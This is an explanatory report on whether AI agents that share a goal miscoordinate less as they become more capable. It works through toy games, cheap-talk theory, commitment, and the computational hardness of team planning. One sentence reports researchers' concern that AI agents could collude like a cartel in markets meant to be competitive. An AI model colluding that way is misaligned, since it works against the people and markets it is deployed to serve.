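# Whether Miscoordination Among AI Agents with Shared Goals Shrinks as They Become More Capable

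## What miscoordination is and how one would know it was shrinking

Miscoordination occurs when agents want the same outcome but fail to bring it about because their actions do not fit together. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) describes a video of two driverless Waymo cars that hesitated at a narrow passage, each trying to let the other through. Both would have gained if either had gone first.

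AI researchers have worked for decades on teams of programs that pursue one goal. The problem has become more pressing because companies now deploy AI agents, programs that carry out a task over many steps with little supervision, and these agents increasingly interact with one another. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a survey for the Cooperative AI Foundation, consider it reasonable to expect that miscoordination will tend to decline as AI systems improve, though they allow for trouble in the near term. Manheim (2018), in *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, expected failures among interacting systems to get worse as the systems grow more complex and more numerous. These predictions may not conflict, because the two works use "failure" in different senses. Part of the disagreement is therefore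 about definitions, which one can settle before looking at any experiment.

### Common interest and what it excludes

In a common-interest setting, all agents rank all outcomes identically. Game theorists model this as a game in which every player receives the same payoff for any given combination of actions. Hammond and colleagues write that optimal behaviour is fairly well defined in such a setting, and agents miscoordinate to the extent that they fall short of it. Miscoordination is therefore a matter of degree. Two agents who collect 9 of 10 available points have miscoordinated a little, even if nothing visibly went wrong.

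"Identically" is meant strictly here. If two runners each want the only gold medal, their goals have the same form, and swapping the runners would not change the description of the race, but the first runner's favorite outcome is one the second would hate. Hammond and colleagues call such objectives symmetric and keep the term common interest for cases like a team whose members win a prize together or not at all. The difference is easy to overlook with software. A firm can give two copies of one model the same instruction, to get the best price for its client, but the copies will have opposing goals if one client is selling to the other.

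Exact common interest is rare among people, since even teammates may care who scores the winning point. AI agents can have it more easily, because one person or company can give several of them the same goal. Several agents may be needed because parts of the task must happen at the same time in different places, because the whole task is too much for one agent, or because a spare is useful if one breaks down. The analysis often applies to nearly identical interests too. For example, two drivers on the same road have far more to lose from a collision than either could gain from risky overtaking.

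Game theorists call a setting mixed-motive when the agents' goals overlap but are not identical. Hammond and colleagues define conflict as any outcome in such a setting that is off the Pareto frontier, meaning that at least one agent could have done better without another doing worse. Examples include wars, lawsuits and the exhaustion of a fishery. Conflict and miscoordination can look alike from outside, since both leave the agents with less than they could have had. But a party to a conflict may have reason to bluff, threaten or break its word, and greater ability can make it better at all three. Hammond and colleagues therefore think that outcomes in mixed-motive settings could even get worse as AI improves. Agents with the same goals have no such reason to deceive or threaten each other, so their failures must have a cause other than their goals.

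Manheim defines coordination failure more broadly, as any clash between agents with "potentially compatible goals", which includes much that Hammond and colleagues would call conflict. One of his models does satisfy the narrower definition. Several agents bid for a fixed resource, and each gets a share in proportion to its bid. Money spent on bids is no longer available for using the resource. If every agent halved its bid, the shares would stay the same and all of them would have money left over. But agents that do not coordinate bid too much, and according to Manheim this happens even when they all have the same reward function.

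In the smallest example of a common-interest game, two drivers approach each other on an unmarked road, and each must keep to their own left or right. The shared payoff is 1 if they pass safely and 0 if they collide.

| | Driver B keeps left | Driver B keeps right |
|---|---|---|
| Driver A keeps left | 1 | 0 |
| Driver A keeps right | 0 | 1 |

Each cell holds one number because both drivers receive it. Two cells tie for the highest number, and nothing in the table favours either. The drivers can know the whole table, want the same thing, reason without error and still crash, because keeping left is safe only if the other driver does too. If each tosses a coin, they pass safely half the time. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of robots that learn to avoid collisions by practising with copies of themselves.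 Each training run settles at random on swerving left or right, so robots from separate runs crash in half of their encounters. A rule such as keeping left is a convention, meaning one of several equally good ways to coordinate that work only if everyone follows the same one.

### Three best scores

How far a team falls short of the optimum depends on how the optimum is defined. Three definitions are useful, and they differ in what the agents are allowed to share.

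The standard model of a team is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. At each step the world changes, every agent chooses an action, and a single reward depends on the state of the world and on all the agents' actions. As *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (2013) sets out, each agent must base its decisions on its own local observations. A policy for agent *i* is a rule that maps the history of *i*'s observations and actions to *i*'s next action. A joint policy is a full plan for the team, made up of one such rule for each agent.

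The highest benchmark is the pooled-information score, *P*, which is the best the group could achieve if every agent saw everything that any agent sees. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a model of this case, the multi-agent POMDP, in which the agents share all their observations and a central policy can map the group's combined history to a combined action.

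A stricter benchmark, *B*, is the best score the agents could get with a plan agreed beforehand. They may settle every detail of a joint policy, but once the task begins, each agent sees only what it would normally see. *B* cannot exceed *P*, because agents with pooled information could ignore the extra information and carry out the same plan.

The best score without prior agreement, *N*, is what separately designed agents could achieve if they shared general principles but no plan for the particular task. The idea comes from research on zero-shot coordination, which means acting well with an independently developed partner without any earlier contact or joint training. In *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) imagine several designers whose agents will have to interact in tasks that nobody can foresee, such as cars from different firms in new traffic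 situations. The designers may agree on a learning rule, a general method for turning a task into a policy, but not on the policies it produces. *N* cannot exceed *B*, because the agents could have agreed in advance to do whatever they end up doing.

If *A* is the average score that the agents actually get, their total shortfall from the pooled score splits into three parts:

*P* − *A* = (*P* − *B*) + (*B* − *N*) + (*N* − *A*)

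*P* − *B* is the loss from information that stays separate, *B* − *N* is the loss from the lack of prior agreement, and *N* − *A* is the loss from the agents' own mistakes. This report introduces the split for accounting purposes. The works above each supply a piece of it but do not use it. For a team that agreed on its plan in advance, the middle part does not apply, and the loss from mistakes is *B* − *A*.

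On the unmarked road, *P* and *B* are both 1 and *N* is 1/2. The drivers who toss coins make no mistake, and all of their loss comes from the lack of agreement. If they had a third option, such as both slowing to a crawl for a sure payoff of 0.8, *N* would rise to 0.8.

*N* is the hardest of the three scores to define, because somebody has to decide what counts as a general principle. Two drivers who both know they are in France have no plan for this stretch of road, but knowing the country raises their *N* from 1/2 to 1. Hu and colleagues exclude such help by assuming that the agents have no common labels for actions or observations, so that one agent's "left" does not correspond to the other's. The method they recommend, other-play, trains an agent to do well with randomly relabelled versions of its partner, but Treutlein and colleagues showed that in some games several incompatible policies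 do equally well by this standard. They added a rule for breaking such ties and proved the revised method optimal, but pointed out that the rule is itself an arbitrary agreement, which zero-shot coordination is supposed to do without. Their alternative, which they offer only as an informal starting point, lets designers share high-level ideas but no code, parameters or random seeds. A figure for *N* therefore means little unless one states what the agents are assumed to have in common.

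### Cat and Dog

A toy game from Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2021), in *Off-Belief Learning*, makes the three scores concrete. Alice sees an animal, which is a cat or a dog with equal probability. Bob sits behind a wall and cannot see it. Alice has four options:

- turn on a light on Bob's side, for free;
- leave the light off, for free;
- remove the wall so that Bob can see the animal, which costs 5;
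- bail out, which ends the game with a reward of 1.

If Alice has not bailed out, Bob either guesses the animal or bails out himself for a reward of 0.5. The reward is 10 for a right guess and -10 for a wrong one. All rewards are joint.

If the players pool their information, Bob knows the animal from the start and guesses right, so *P* is 10. If they agree on a plan beforehand, such as "on" for cat and "off" for dog, Bob can learn the animal from the light without lowering the score, so *B* is also 10.

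Using the light without an agreed code is a gamble, because the opposite code would have worked just as well. If Alice and Bob each pick a code at random, they match half the time and average 10/2 − 10/2 = 0. If Bob can't interpret the light, he does better to bail out for 0.5, and if Alice foresees this, she does better to bail out before him for 1. Removing the wall is better than any of these, because Bob then sees the animal and guesses right. The pair finishes with 10 − 5 = 5, so *N* is 5.

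If Bob will guess, and Alice thinks he will read her signal as she intends with probability *p*, using the light is worth 10*p* − 10(1 − *p*), or 20*p* − 10. That exceeds 5 only when *p* is above 3/4.

Hu and colleagues trained ten agents separately with each of three methods and then let the Alice of one run play with the Bob of another. This is cross-play, the test of an agent with a separately produced partner, as opposed to self-play, in which an agent trains or takes its test with a copy of itself. Agents from self-play training had all learned to use the light, and scored +10 in about half of the pairings and −10 in the others. A second group came from the lowest useful level of a "cognitive hierarchy", where an agent learns the best reply to a partner who acts at random. These agents simply bailed out. The third method was the authors' own off-belief learning, which here keeps an agent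 from reading any conventional meaning into its partner's past actions, and its agents removed the wall. The split of each group's shortfall follows from the scores:

| Training method | Average score with a stranger | Loss from separate information | Loss from lack of agreement | Loss from mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | about 0 | 0 | 5 | about 5 |
| Cognitive hierarchy, first level | 1 | 0 | 5 | 4 |
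| Off-belief learning | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 |

The self-play agents' behaviour in the first row is a "mistake" only in relation to the job of playing with strangers. They did exactly what their training rewarded, and they scored 10 with the partners they had trained with. The last column can be negative. Two agents that always happen to use the same code will score 10, which is 5 above *N*. If such a surplus persists over many pairings, the agents probably had more in common than the calculation of *N* assumed, perhaps because they learned from the same data.

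In the original game, the light can carry everything Bob needs, so *P* and *B* are equal. If we add a rabbit, make the three animals equally likely and keep the single light, *P* is still 10. An agreed plan can assign "on" to the cat and "off" to the dog, but this leaves no signal for the rabbit, so Alice's best option when she sees one is to remove the wall. *B* falls to (10 + 10 + 5)/3 = 25/3, or about 8.3. *N* stays at 5, because removing the wall works for any animal. Strangers who play faultlessly still lose 5 in total, but the loss now consists of 5/3 from having separate information and 10/3 from having no agreed plan.

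With *n* animals, the agreed plan earns (20 + 5(*n* − 2))/*n*, or 5 + 10/*n*, which falls to 6 with ten animals. As the number of animals grows, a prior agreement about the light is worth less, and more of the loss comes from how little one light can convey.

Repetition, by contrast, reduces the loss from having no prior agreement. Hayler and colleagues also use a ten-round version, with levers and symbols in place of the animals and the light, where playing safe every time yields 50 points. Suppose Alice signals from the start and keeps to her code, while Bob adjusts his reading of it. His first guess is equally likely to be right or wrong and earns 0 points on average, but the result teaches him the code, so each of the other nine rounds earns 10. Strangers who share that one principle can therefore expect 90 of the 100 points that an agreed plan would bring. Without prior agreement, they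 lose an average of 1 point a round, down from 5.

### What "shrinks" can mean

People who predict that miscoordination will shrink as agents become more capable may be predicting quite different things, and evidence for one prediction may not bear on the others.

A prediction may concern a fixed task or whatever tasks people give agents at the time. On two-animal Cat and Dog, more capable agents may well come closer to the best score with each generation. But people give more capable agents longer projects with more participants and more private information, so the shortfall on current tasks can grow while the shortfall on every fixed test falls. This can happen even if the agents make no mistakes. A pair with a perfect agreed plan loses nothing to separate information when there are two animals, 5/3 when there are three, and 4 when there are ten. Manheim's forecast concerns the tasks agents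 are given at the time, since he ties it to growing complexity and wider deployment. It also covers attacks and exploitation between agents, so it is only partly about miscoordination in the narrow sense.

The choice of partner matters as much as the choice of task. In Cat and Dog, the self-play agents that Hu and colleagues trained have no shortfall with their own partners but a shortfall of about 10 with agents from other runs. A developer who tests agents only with copies of themselves could therefore see years of improvement and learn nothing about how well they coordinate with other agents. That may matter little to a company that runs a team of agents on one model, but a carmaker whose vehicles share the road with competitors' vehicles has to care about it.

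Whether miscoordination is shrinking also depends on whether one measures the rate of failure or the total number of failures. Suppose agents fail in one encounter out of a hundred and meet a thousand times a day, which makes ten failures a day. If the rate falls to one in a thousand while daily encounters rise to a million, there are a thousand failures a day. Miscoordination has then fallen by nine tenths as a rate and risen a hundredfold as a total.

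Averages can mislead even when the number of encounters stays the same. Hayler and colleagues compare two ways of playing a small card game, one that earns 8 points every time and one that earns 10 points in 80% of games and nothing in the rest. The averages are equal, but the first way is clearly more robust, so they report a failure rate beside the average score. Similarly, in Cat and Dog, an Alice who uses the light when *p* is exactly 3/4 earns 5 points on average, as much as she would by removing the wall, but loses 10 points in a quarter of games. Percentages of the optimum also have no clear meaning once scores go below zero, a problem that differences such as *P* − *A* avoid.

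A shortfall can shrink to zero or stop at a floor above zero. For strangers who play a single round of Cat and Dog, the average shortfall from *P* cannot fall below 5 however well they reason. A graph of their average score against their ability might climb from 0 towards 5 and then go flat. Early in the climb, nobody could tell from the curve alone whether it was heading for 5 or for 10. To find out, one has to work out *P*, *B* and *N* for the task, which is easy in a toy game but can be very hard elsewhere. The floor depends on the situation, so agents who can change the situation can lower it. In the game with three animals, a second light on Bob's side would remove the loss from separate information. A short conversation the day before would remove the loss from lack of agreement.

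### What "more capable" can mean

Capability can also mean several things. Hammond and colleagues mention communication and reasoning about others as the abilities whose growth should help agents coordinate, and one can add general reasoning and computing power.

Better reasoning, meaning working out more accurately what follows from the rules of a known game, corrects mistakes. If Alice reasons better, she sees that the light is a gamble and removes the wall. But better reasoning cannot get her past 5, because flawless reasoning gives only 5 when nothing else connects her to Bob.

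Alice might do better if she is skilled at modelling others. If she can correctly predict which code this particular Bob would use more than three times in four, she should use the light, and the pair will do better than *N*. This requires Bob to have a steady habit. If Bob is also trying to predict Alice, the right choice for each depends on a guess about the other's guess.

Communication covers both an agent's skill in expressing itself and the channel available to it. One can improve without the other, as when Alice becomes more eloquent but still has only one light to signal with.

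Computing power hardly matters in Cat and Dog, which has few enough possible plans to list by hand. In a large task, finding the joint policy that achieves *B* takes a lot of computation, and a team with too little computing power may have to settle for a much worse plan. The split above attributes that loss to mistakes, even though the agents may have done nothing wrong with the resources they had.

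A new language model usually differs from its predecessor in several of these respects at once, so one cannot tell from a change in its scores alone which ability was responsible. Hayler and colleagues tested language models on Cat and Dog and other small games and found that neither greater capability nor more reasoning effort reliably improved zero-shot coordination.

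## The argument that more capable agents will coordinate

Cat and Dog is hard because Alice cannot speak to Bob. If she could tell him which animal it is, the pair would score 10 without using a code or removing the wall. The case for expecting miscoordination to fade starts from the fact that agents built on language models can usually message each other in plain language.

Hammond and colleagues describe a simple way for agents with the same preferences to coordinate if they can communicate. One agent announces what it intends to do, and the others do the same. The leader has no incentive to lie and the followers have none to deviate, because they all want the same result. On the unmarked road, one driver radios that she is keeping left, the other keeps left too, and they pass safely every time instead of half the time.

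Talking can make up for missing information as well as for the lack of an agreed plan. In the version of Cat and Dog with three animals, strangers score 5 without talking. If they talk before the animal appears, they score about 8.3, the same as a pair with an agreed plan. If they talk afterwards, they score the full 10, because Alice can name the animal. The only remaining losses then come from the agents' own mistakes, which better reasoning reduces. So if agents can talk freely and keep getting better at reasoning, one would expect their shortfall to approach zero, even when measured against the pooled-information score.

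Hammond and colleagues worry that both conflict and collusion could get worse as AI improves. By collusion they mean cooperation in settings where people want the agents to compete, such as markets. The skill that helps a team agree on a plan would help a cartel just as much.

### Why agents with the same goal can believe each other

Economists call a message cheap talk when sending it has no direct effect on payoffs, it binds nobody, and the listener can't check it. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) argues that such messages still affect payoffs once people act on them. A misinformed listener makes a poor choice, and if the two parties' interests are close enough, that choice hurts the speaker too. The paper is replying to some economists' doubt that cheap talk can achieve anything, since nothing stops the speaker from lying.

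Farrell and Rabin apply two tests to a statement about the speaker's own plans. The statement is self-signaling if the speaker wants the listener to believe it when it is true and not otherwise. It is self-committing if the speaker has a reason to carry it out once she thinks the listener believes it. In their example, Susan and Roberto want to eat together in a town with three equally good restaurants and a worse diner. Each gets a payoff of 3 if they meet at a good restaurant, 1 if they meet at the diner, and nothing or less if they eat apart. Susan says she is going to the second restaurant. She wants Roberto to believe her only if she is really going there, so her statement is self-signaling. It is also self-committing, because once she thinks he believes her, she expects to find him there and wants to go. They meet there, and each gets 3.

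Without talking, they might both head for the diner because the station is the obvious place to look for someone. A focal point is an option that stands out, so that each person chooses it because they expect the other to. Farrell and Rabin observe that focal points are seldom the best option because they are not tailored to the occasion. Here the focal point would give each of them a payoff of 1 instead of 3.

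In 1990 the game theorist Robert Aumann raised a doubt about agreements that rest on talk alone. Farrell and Rabin illustrate it with two hunters, Artemis and Calliope. Artemis's payoff comes first in each cell:

| | Calliope hunts stag | Calliope hunts rabbits |
|---|---|---|
| Artemis hunts stag | 9, 9 | 0, 8 |
| Artemis hunts rabbits | 8, 0 | 7, 7 |

If Artemis says that she will hunt stag and thinks Calliope believes her, she does best to keep her word, so the statement is self-committing. But it is not self-signaling, because Artemis wants Calliope to hunt stag even if she plans to hunt rabbits. She would then have the rabbits to herself and get 8 instead of 7. Since Artemis would promise to hunt stag whatever she planned, on Aumann's reasoning Calliope learns nothing from the promise. Calliope should hunt stag only if she thinks the probability *p* that Artemis will do so is at least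 7/8, the point at which her expected payoff from stag, 9*p*, equals her expected payoff from rabbits, 8*p* + 7(1 − *p*).

The difficulty disappears if the hunters share their catch equally, so that they have one payoff between them:

| | Calliope hunts stag | Calliope hunts rabbits |
|---|---|---|
| Artemis hunts stag | 9 | 4 |
| Artemis hunts rabbits | 4 | 7 |

If Artemis plans to hunt rabbits and tricks Calliope into hunting stag, Artemis now gets 4 instead of 7, so she wants Calliope to know her real plan.

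In any game with one shared payoff, an agent cannot gain by lying about what it will do. Write *u*(*a*, *c*) for the payoff when Artemis does *a* and Calliope does *c*, and suppose Artemis has settled on *a*. If Calliope knows this, she picks the *c* that maximizes *u*(*a*, *c*), and a false belief cannot lead her to a better choice. If Artemis announces her part in the best joint plan, Calliope's best reply gives them the highest possible payoff, and neither can gain by doing anything else. The same reasoning applies to statements about what an agent has seen, such as which animal is on Alice's side of the wall.

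The proof assumes that Calliope responds well to the truth. If Artemis expects her to respond badly, Artemis may have a reason to mislead her even though they share a goal. Leaders therefore have more reason to be honest with more competent followers.

Experiments with people suggest that the incentive to mislead matters, though less than Aumann's logic implies. Charness (2000), in *Self-Serving Cheap Talk*, ran games like the first hunting table with students in Barcelona. When one player sent a written message before both chose, they reached the better outcome in 86% of pairings. Without messages they reached it in 13% to 21%, depending on the payoffs. When the sender had to choose an action before writing the message, behaviour came closer to Aumann's prediction. Charness also cites a study in which both players announced their plans. After both announced the better option, players chose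 it 50% of the time in a game with Aumann's incentive to mislead, and 96% of the time in a game without it.

Talk works this well only when goals match closely. Farrell (1987), in *Cheap Talk, Coordination, and Entry*, studied firms deciding whether to enter a market with room for only one. He showed that cheap talk helps the firms coordinate partially, but cannot produce complete coordination if their interests conflict even slightly.

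### Other reasons for optimism

Agents that can predict each other have less need to communicate. Hammond and colleagues note that some agents based on language models appear to have a form of theory of mind, the ability to represent what others believe and intend. Many AI systems also derive from the same base model, a general model that developers adapt for particular uses, which may make it easier for them to reason about one another. If Alice and Bob both come from a model that tends to use "on" for cat, they may score 10 with the light at their first meeting. But later training can make models from the same base behave differently. In an experiment by Hammond and colleagues, versions of one model trained on different countries' driving rules got in each other's way.

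Agents could also create their own protocols, or rules for communication. Hammond and colleagues suggest that safety-critical work may require protocols, which people or the agents themselves could devise. A team that keeps losing details when one agent hands work to another could agree on a standard form for the handover. Each protocol then serves as a prior agreement for later tasks.

Wei Dai, a computer engineer, made a more sweeping argument. In *trade or merge?*, Dai (2008) compared two ways for companies to cooperate. They can trade, but then they have to bargain and enforce contracts, and they miss opportunities because neither side knows everything the other does. Or they can merge, which avoids some of these problems but adds the problem of keeping managers and employees acting in the owners' interests. Dai suggested that merging might be much more attractive for AIs, because two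 of them could create a third to replace them both. He later described this as combining their utility functions, the numerical scores by which each ranks outcomes.

Dai (2019), in *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*, added a way for agents to coordinate that does not depend on explicit utility functions. Copies of an artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI with roughly the full range of human intellectual abilities, could run much larger parts of the economy than any company does now if they all served one person. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, explained in a comment on the post that coordination costs among human employees grow faster than the company does, which eventually limits its size, and that AGI would remove many of these costs. *What fully automated firms will look like* predicts that firms run entirely by AI will resemble a single intelligence from the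 outside, with ideas spreading instantly and in full among millions of copies.

Much of this argument concerns conflict. Dai has said that most real-world coordination costs seem to come from differences in values, which merging or copying agents removes. But miscoordination in the narrow sense occurs among agents that already share a goal, like the drivers on the unmarked road, who would gain nothing by merging their utility functions. The forecast of firms that share every idea does bear on miscoordination, since it implies that agents will reach the pooled-information score. However, it assumes that information can travel as fast and as fully as the work requires.

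Dai also gives a reason that does not depend on merging. AI designers can explore a much wider range of minds than biological evolution did, and some of those minds must be far better at coordinating than people are. Coordination brings a competitive advantage, so designers will look for it, though he accepts that they might sacrifice some of it for other qualities. One reader objected that this variety could make coordination harder, since AIs that differ from one another more than humans do may find each other harder to predict. Selection also favours only the kinds of coordination that someone measures. A company whose own agents interfere with each other will notice the problem and fix it, but it has less chance to notice how they would work with the agents of a company it has never dealt with.

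The discussion thread *Why should we expect AIs to coordinate well* opens with several doubts. The poster compares AIs reading each other's code to people trying to coordinate by looking at each other's brain scans, which would tell them little without far better methods of interpretation. AIs may resemble one another because of similar training, but the poster thinks this is even more true of humans. A short reply makes the optimistic case that sufficiently intelligent AIs will see that coordination gets them more of what they want, and will be intelligent enough to overcome the obstacles. This argument is persuasive only if intelligence can overcome those obstacles.

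### What announce-and-follow requires

The agents need a usable communication channel, and whether they have one depends mainly on their situation. Hammond and colleagues expect language models to make failures from lack of communication rarer, but they see a continuing risk where decisions take a split second or messages use too many resources. Privacy rules can also keep agents from sharing what they know. A more capable agent may pack more meaning into a narrow channel, or build a better one if it has the time and permission. But it cannot use a single on/off light to show, at one glance, which of three animals it has seen. Faster thinking can even make delays more troublesome. Suppose a question and its answer take a tenth of a second. An agent that makes one decision a second can consult its partner about each, but one that makes a thousand a second will make a hundred before it hears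 back. If the channel sometimes loses messages, the sender also cannot be sure what the receiver knows.

The agents must also notice that there is something to coordinate. Hammond and colleagues point out that this may not be obvious in unfamiliar settings. Suppose one coding agent renames a function while another writes new code that calls it by the old name. Either could easily send a message, but neither sees a reason to. A better programmer will think to ask who else uses the function, but only if it has some sign that another agent is at work.

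Manheim doubts that intelligence will be enough to make AI agents coordinate. In *Collaboration-by-Design versus Emergent Collaboration*, he finds it unclear whether even a general AI capable of introspection would "just solve it" by noticing the problem and working on it, given that people often fail to. Most research on multi-agent systems, he writes, assumes that the agents were built to cooperate. The Contract Net protocol of 1980, for example, lets programs set up markets for dealing with one another. Manheim considers getting collaboration from agents that nobody designed for it a very different problem. He thinks designing agents to collaborate would be much easier, but that competition between AI developers makes this unlikely.

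Manheim's comparison with people is weaker when agents share goals, because many human failures involve people who want different things. A commenter on his post expected general AI to have a theory of mind and to collaborate much as humans do, with many of the same flaws. A reply said that humans don't collaborate by default either, but do so because of social pressure during evolution, and mainly through social structures rather than individual effort. If that is right, more capable agents could be little better at coordinating until they also acquired suitable institutions.

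Agents that talk to each other must also interpret messages the same way, and Farrell and Rabin show that reasoning alone cannot guarantee this. In one of their examples, a job applicant wants the employer to know whether her ability is high or low, because she would be unhappy in the wrong job. She could say "swordfish" for high and "sauerkraut" for low, provided the employer understood the code. But the employer could also rationally ignore everything she says, and then she would have no reason to say anything meaningful. Farrell and Rabin dismiss this outcome as absurd for people who share a language, but the shared language is an extra assumption. Lo (2007), in *Language and Coordination Games*, likewise notes that adding a round of talk to a coordination game does not make coordination the only possible prediction. She therefore builds common knowledge of language into the model, meaning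 that everyone knows the language, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on.

Language models get most of this from training on the same human languages. But sharing English does not guarantee that words refer to the same things in a given task. Hammond and colleagues warn that agents may have different interfaces to the same tools. If one agent numbers the columns of a spreadsheet from zero and another from one, "delete column 3" will mean different things to them. A capable agent may suspect the mismatch and ask for the column's title, so in this case intelligence can partly make up for the lack of a shared convention.

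Agents also have to settle whose plan to follow. Farrell and Rabin compare two people who announce conflicting plans to pedestrians who keep stepping aside in the same direction. If Susan and Roberto each name one of the three good restaurants at random at the same time, they agree one time in three. If they keep trying until they match, the chance that they still disagree is (2/3)⁵, or about 13%, after five attempts and below 2% after ten. Farrell and Rabin conclude that the problem disappears in games of pure coordination if the players can talk long enough. An obvious leader saves that time, and people who deploy a team of agents can appoint one. Intelligence is not always enough to pick a leader, because exact copies in identical positions will all reach the same decision about whether to speak.

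The leader then needs a good plan. With more than two agents, it generally has to announce more than its own action. If a robot tells two others only that it will lift the front of a table, they still have to choose between the two back corners, and both may reach for the same one. The leader must assign a part to each agent, so it has to learn what the others can see and do. General ability helps most with this planning, since better reasoning and more computing power yield better plans. For some tasks, however, finding the best joint plan takes more computation than any leader could realistically perform.

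Finally, each agent has to know that the others share its goal. Suppose Calliope hears Artemis promise to hunt stag but is unsure who Artemis is. With probability *q*, Artemis is a teammate who will share the catch and keep her word. Otherwise she is a stranger who will hunt rabbits and keep her own catch. Calliope's expected payoff is 9*q* if she hunts stag and 4*q* + 7(1 − *q*) if she hunts rabbits, so she should trust the promise only if *q* is at least 7/12, or about 58%. She may therefore ignore a teammate's honest message because she cannot tell it from a stranger's lie. More intelligence may help her judge who Artemis is from past behaviour, but it may also help a stranger imitate a teammate. A company that runs all the agents can solve this problem with a secure way of identifying them.

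### Commitment and disclosure

Sufficiently advanced agents might not need trust if they could bind themselves to a course of action or open their programs to inspection. In *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni (2022) consider how far these two abilities would prevent costly conflict. Some conflicts occur because one side hides information, such as its military strength, and others because neither side can credibly promise to keep the peace. AGIs might avoid both kinds by letting others inspect copies of them, or by building a successor whose goal is to carry out a treaty.

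Clifton and colleagues treat miscoordination as a separate cause of conflict, which commitment and disclosure do not remove by themselves. Rational agents can fail to settle on a peaceful outcome even when one is available that no side would gain by abandoning alone. Their central example is incompatible commitments, where each side commits to accepting only certain settlements before it knows what the other has committed to, and no settlement satisfies both. However good agents are at proving their commitments, they will sometimes have to make them while uncertain about those of others.

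The sides in this example want different settlements, so it is a case of conflict as Hammond and colleagues define it, but the point also applies to agents with identical goals. The drivers on the unmarked road have no reason to hide anything or break a promise. Yet if they make binding commitments at the same moment, one to the left and one to the right, they are certain to crash. Disclosure can also fail to help. If each car's program is to do whatever the other car does, each can read the other's whole program and still not know which side to take, because left and right fit both programs equally well.

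Announce-and-follow solves this by having one driver commit first and the other respond. When neither can go first, Clifton and colleagues suggest conditional commitments, in which agents whose first commitments clash move to a second procedure for resolving the clash, and to a third if that fails. The drivers could each have a rule to brake and renegotiate when they are on a collision course. This works only if their rules are compatible.

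## Joint plans that are too hard to compute

A leader must find a plan before announcing it, and the number of possible plans grows so fast with the length of a task that often nobody can be sure of finding the best one. This difficulty arises because the agents must later act on separate information, and it remains even if they trust each other completely and can talk as much as they like before the task begins.

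### Counting joint policies

The formal definition of a Dec-POMDP, the standard model of a team, has these parts:

- a set of agents;
- a finite set of states of the world, including a starting state;
- a finite set of actions and a finite set of observations for each agent;
- a probability *T*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) that the world moves from state *s* to state *s*′ when the agents take the joint action *a*, which lists one action for each of them;
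- a probability *O*(*o* | *a*, *s*′) that they then receive the joint observation *o*, of which each agent sees only its own part;
- a reward *R*(*s*, *a*), which all the agents share;
- a horizon *h*, the number of steps in the task.

The value of a joint policy is the expected sum of *R* over the *h* steps. *B* is the highest value of any joint policy, which is the best score the agents can get with a plan agreed beforehand.

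Suppose two agents each have two actions and two possible observations. At the first step an agent has seen nothing, at the second it has seen one of two observations, and at the third one of four sequences. Over *h* steps it must prepare for 1 + 2 + 4 + … = 2^*h* − 1 situations. With two actions to choose from in each situation, it has 2^(2^*h* − 1) policies, and the number of joint policies is the square of that.

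| Steps | Situations each agent must prepare for | Policies for each agent | Joint policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 8 | 64 |
| 3 | 7 | 128 | 16,384 |
| 4 | 15 | 32,768 | about 1.07 billion |
| 5 | 31 | about 2.1 billion | about 4.6 × 10¹⁸ |

Adding agents makes the list even longer. *The Curious Case of Exploding DecPOMDPs* (2026) considers large teams with groups of interchangeable members. A planner can then record how many agents take each action or make each observation instead of tracking each agent, which makes the description of the task much smaller. But the number of policies explodes, because each policy must cover every possible count.

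### How hard the best plan is to find

Searching a long list can still be easy if a clever method skips nearly all of it. In the 2002 version of *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, Daniel Bernstein, Robert Givan, Neil Immerman and Shlomo Zilberstein showed that the search for a joint policy is hard. They asked whether a given Dec-POMDP has a joint policy that reaches a target score, and proved that this question is NEXP-complete, even for two agents and even when the horizon is shorter than the number of states. Finding the best policy is at least as hard, because its score would answer the question for every target.

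NEXP, or nondeterministic exponential time, is the class of yes-or-no problems that an imaginary machine could solve in exponential time if it always guessed correctly. For a Dec-POMDP, the machine would guess a joint policy, write it down and check its score. A problem is NEXP-complete if it is in this class and every other problem in the class can be efficiently translated into it. Team planning is therefore as hard as any problem in NEXP.

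A polynomial-time method is one whose running time never exceeds some fixed power of the length of the problem's description. Some problems in NEXP provably have no such method. A polynomial-time method for Dec-POMDPs would solve those problems too, so none exists, and no future AI system could find one. This result is firmer than the usual evidence that a problem is hard, which depends on the unproven belief that P and NP, two smaller classes, are different. Bernstein and colleagues also show that the worst cases take longer than exponential time if NEXP differs from EXP, the class of problems that ordinary machines can solve in exponential time. Most theorists believe that these two classes differ.

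The problem is easier for a single agent with an incomplete view of the world. It is PSPACE-complete, so a computer can solve it with memory that grows only polynomially. Exact methods for one agent take exponential time in the worst case, whereas any method for a team probably needs doubly exponential time, which grows like 2^(2^*n*), according to the 2000 version of the same paper. If the single agent can see the whole state, polynomial time is enough. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) describes partial observation and decentralisation as two separate sources of difficulty that compound.

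### Why separate observations make planning harder

A team that pools its information has more policies to choose from than one that doesn't, so the number of policies cannot explain the difference. In the example with two actions and two observations per agent, the pooled team has four joint actions and four joint observations. Over three steps, it must choose a joint action for each of 1 + 4 + 16 = 21 situations, which gives 4²¹, or about 4.4 × 10¹², possible policies, compared with 16,384 for the team with separate information.

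The pooled team's problem is easier because a planner can deal with each situation separately. Once it knows everything that anyone has seen, it can work out how likely each state is and choose the best joint action without considering what the team would have done after different observations. It can therefore explore one branch of the tree of possible futures, record the branch's value, clear the rest of its memory and move on to the next.

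When observations stay separate, the branches depend on each other. If two situations differ only in what Alice saw, Bob can't tell them apart and must act the same way in both. Alice's best action, in turn, depends on what Bob would do after each sequence of observations he might have made, so the planner has to consider an exponential number of choices together. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* attributes the jump from PSPACE to NEXP to the agents' lack of a common belief about the state.

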